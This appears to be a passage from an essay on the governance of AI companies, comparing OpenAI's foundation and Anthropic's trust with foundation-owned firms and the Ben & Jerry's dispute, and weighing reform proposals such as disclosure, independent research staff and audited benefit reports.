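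The state attorneys general had unusual leverage in 2025, though, because investors had made their money conditional on a new structure that OpenAI could not safely adopt while two states might challenge it in court. California faced pressure too. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed leaving the state if it blocked the plan, although Altman later wrote that he had told the attorney general, Rob Bonta, that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if sued. When a company needs nothing from the state, an official who wants a change has to rely on a slow and uncertain lawsuit.

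Officials may also use their leverage for purposes other than the charity's. A charitable trust that supports a school for children in need controls Hershey, the chocolate company. In 2002 the trust planned to sell the company, which threatened local jobs. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale, and the trustees gave up. The law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later found that Hershey's share price rose by more than a quarter on news of the plan and fell when the trustees abandoned it. The sale would probably have made the trust richer, but the attorney general used his power mainly for voters who worked at Hershey.

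Anthropic has no equivalent official behind its trust, because the trust is not a charity.

### Whether a bad reputation costs enough

Even if all three premises are true, a company may keep its mission if abandoning it would hurt the business more than keeping it. Anthropic, for example, could lose customers who value its reputation for care and researchers who could work almost anywhere. Employees used their leverage to restore Altman, and they could also use it against a board that ordered something they thought was dangerous.

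Reputation protects a commitment only where outsiders can see what the company did and care about it. Few people seem to have noticed when xAI gave up its benefit corporation status, since more than 15 months passed before CNBC reported it. Reputation is likely to protect a famous promise, such as a refusal to build certain weapons, much better than the thoroughness of a test that nobody outside the company will read about.

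The conclusion is too strong if it means that the mission will always yield to profit. OpenAI's committee has formally asked for two delays, and Anthropic gave up revenue by holding back a model. But the argument is about cases in which the people guarding the mission overrule determined managers at great expense, and neither company has disclosed one.

### Companies that foundations have owned for decades

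Foundations have controlled some large companies for generations. Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has studied such companies for some 30 years, mostly in Denmark, where they are common. In 2004 he and Caspar Rose reported that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange had performed no worse than others, although economists might expect them to do badly because no owner gets rich by making them efficient. In 2018 Thomsen and three colleagues found that foundation-owned companies survived longer, replaced their managers less often and borrowed less.

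Founders usually hand a foundation a company that is already successful, which may partly explain why these companies survive longer. Even so, the findings are good evidence that a company can stay in business without profit-seeking owners in control.

They provide much less information about whether a foundation will sacrifice profit. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) compares several companies by the purpose of their controlling body and by whether they have outside investors.

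| Company | Who controls it | What the control is for | Outside investors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk | A foundation | A stable company, and income for research and charity | Yes |
| Hershey | A charitable trust | Income for a school | Yes |
| Bosch | An industrial trust | Keeping the company independent; most profits paid out go to a charity | No |
| Patagonia | A purpose trust | Protecting the company's values; surplus profits go to environmental work | No |
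| OpenAI Group | A foundation | AGI that benefits all of humanity | Yes |
| Anthropic | A trust and the founders | Balancing profit with a public benefit | Yes |

At Novo Nordisk and Hershey, the foundation or trust does more good when the company makes more money, so it has little reason to come into conflict with investors. Bosch and Patagonia have no outside investors. OpenAI and Anthropic have both outside investors and a mission that may require giving up profit.

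Novo Nordisk's foundation used its power over the company's board in October 2025, after the company had lost ground in the American market for obesity drugs. The foundation wanted to replace more directors than the board would accept. The chair and six other directors left, and the foundation's own chair took over as chair of the company. A foundation with most of the votes can therefore remove a company's leaders without destroying the company, which OpenAI's nonprofit could not do in 2023. But Novo Nordisk's foundation acted for commercial reasons, so investors and staff had less cause to resist.

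Research by Thomsen and the law professor Henry Hansmann, as summarised in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, suggests that these companies do better when some distance separates the foundation's directors from the company's managers. OpenAI has very little, since nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The research also suggests that foundation directors need to feel like owners of the business. *Amoral Drift* argues that Anthropic's trustees probably won't, because they serve one-year terms and several have left. Danish foundations of this kind also have a state supervisor, but Anthropic's trust does not.

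Anthropic's new Public Benefit Fund differs from all of these foundations because Anthropic owns the fund, rather than the other way round. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic says it chose a wholly owned company over a charity so that it could switch between forms of giving. The board may add 2% of Anthropic's shares to the fund for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a set baseline.

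### Guardians who answer to no one

Fried and Reiter call people such as the OpenAI Foundation's directors and Anthropic's trustees "self-appointed mission guardians", who choose their own successors and can override investors. Fried and Reiter argue that these guardians may do too much, because nobody can dismiss them or reward them for serving the mission well. The usual criticism is that they will do too little.

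They found only one earlier company whose guardians were in such sharp conflict with its investors. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a separate board, controlled by independent directors who would choose their own successors. These directors could override Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission", while Unilever kept control of finance and operations. For two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private.

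In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. The directors thought the sales conflicted with the social mission. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, an activist investor became involved, and the two sides went to court. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently. Fried and Reiter call this outcome "double trouble" because Unilever's stockholders had suffered and the sales that the directors wanted to stop would continue.

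They see the same pattern in Altman's dismissal, which nearly destroyed OpenAI and led to the departure of most of the directors. Safety-minded researchers later left to start companies that could compete with OpenAI. Fried and Reiter believe the directors acted at least partly for the sake of safety, but the law firm that investigated the dismissal attributed it to a breakdown in trust. If the law firm is right, this was a badly handled dispute over a chief executive, which ordinary boards also have.

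Two cases are very little evidence, and the arrangement at Ben & Jerry's had worked tolerably for 20 years. Fried also gave expert evidence in a private arbitration related to one of these disputes. But the underlying point doesn't depend on the cases, because no one knows who will hold these powers in 2046 or what causes they will care about. Fried and Reiter expect OpenAI's current directors to avoid a confrontation, but think the risk will grow as new people replace them.

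Their preferred protection for investors is Anthropic's "failsafe", under which a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. They wrote before the listing changed Anthropic's voting structure. They expect investors to leave the trust alone when humanity is at risk, and to step in only when the trustees are being unreasonable. This assumes that both sides would agree on which situation they were in, but in a serious dispute over a model, the trustees would say the danger was real and the investors would say the trustees were overreacting.

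The objection that trustees answer to almost nobody also applies to seven founders who hold 50.1% of the votes. An ordinary board answers to stockholders, but they would bear only part of the damage from an AI disaster. Letting investors remove Anthropic's trustees would make the trustees more accountable to investors, but not to the public.

Defenders of concentrated control argue that some purposes need protection from the market. Lichtenberg compares Anthropic's share structure with that of The New York Times, where one family's special shares elect most of the board. Such control has helped newspapers resist owners who might want friendlier coverage. The argument works best when the controllers' purpose is stable and outsiders can judge the results, as newspaper readers can every day. An AI company's safety work is much harder for outsiders to judge.

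Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026) proposes putting AI under many purpose trusts with different priorities, as a more pluralistic alternative to state ownership. If one set of trustees made a mistake, others could take a different approach. Dividing control this way would reduce the danger of giving a few people great power, but it would not help much if a single reckless developer could cause a catastrophe.

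### Proposals for reform

Strengthening the guardians of a company's mission reduces the risk that the company will drift from it, but also gives more power to people who answer to nobody. The most attractive reforms reduce one of these problems without making the other worse.

OpenAI could publish the contract that gives the SSC its approval right, as Anthropic has done with its trust agreement. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies have to disclose so little. Publication would weaken the premise that guardians lack the means to act, since outsiders could see which powers they have and ask why they had not used them. It would also make the guardians easier to criticise. Publishing costs almost nothing, so a refusal is hard to justify except where a clause contains real secrets.

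**Independent staff.** This reform addresses the same premise more directly. If the OpenAI Foundation hired 30 safety researchers at $1 million each, it would spend $30 million a year, about 3% of the $1 billion it planned to spend in its first year of large-scale giving. The researchers would need access to the company's models and could not own shares in it. Anthropic's trust has no money of its own, so the company would have to give it an endowment that managers could not later take back. Better-informed guardians would also be less likely to overreact to a false alarm.

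**Separate boards.** If most of the Foundation's directors had no seat on OpenAI Group's board, investors and managers would have less influence over them. Aprill observes that when directors serve on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Hansmann and Thomsen's research supports some separation, but complete separation could recreate the isolated board of 2023. Observer seats like Christiano's are a sensible compromise if the observers have staff to help them follow up on what they hear.

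Only stockholders can enforce a PBC's balancing duty. Letting employees, or nonprofits approved by an attorney general, sue as well would make directors accountable to people other than stockholders. Wider standing would also invite suits from competitors, as Musk's case against OpenAI shows, so some official approval of plaintiffs seems necessary. But allowing more plaintiffs would achieve little under the present standard, which almost any decision satisfies.

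*AI Governance*, by the investment firm Variant, proposes a mission that a court could measure, such as a promise to release frontier models only after a named safety evaluation. It would also give the mission's guardians the right to block a release, not just to be consulted. A precise promise is easier to enforce but becomes outdated, since an evaluation that was demanding in 2024 may be useless for the models of 2026. The charter could instead require an evaluation that an outside body keeps up to date.

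**Audited benefit reports.** Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* calls for detailed annual reports from AI companies that are PBCs, with independent audits of their data on safety, bias and social effects. It also proposes an ethics officer who could halt products. Audits would give guardians information that managers had not selected, and would make misconduct more damaging to a company's reputation. Because the company pays the auditor, the auditor would need some protection from it. A trust or foundation could provide this by choosing the auditor, which would also give it an independent source of facts.

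Staff would still own shares under all five reforms. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers linking those shares to safety. An employee might receive 1,200 shares after three years without a serious accident, but only 600 after one with an accident in that period. That would weaken the premise that the people with power over directors want profit above all. But it would also give every employee a reason to keep quiet about an accident, and some dangers take much longer than three years to appear. The chapter cites research finding that executives nearly always meet the social and environmental targets in their pay deals, which suggests that boards set easy targets.

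It also proposes raising money through special debt and paying staff and suppliers in cash. With one kind of bond, the company would not have to repay the lender if it met its social goals. With another, the company would borrow at a low interest rate, but the debt would turn into shares if it abandoned the mission, which would reduce other stockholders' stakes and cost them money. Lenders would be hard to find. Anthropic alone has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power, and few people would lend on that scale knowing they would not be repaid if the company met its goals.

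All these reforms also share a limit that Fried and Reiter point out. If a company with guardians turns down a profitable but dangerous project, companies without them will rush to take it up. Tallarita wrote in 2023, as quoted by Board Agenda, that clever corporate governance cannot be "a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks". *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a set of conference slides, presents corporate law as already regulating AI, and notes that Musk and Altman fought over OpenAI's future in the terms of corporate law. But that fight concerned one company's promises. A safety law binding every developer would make it much harder for any board to argue that a competitor would release the model anyway.
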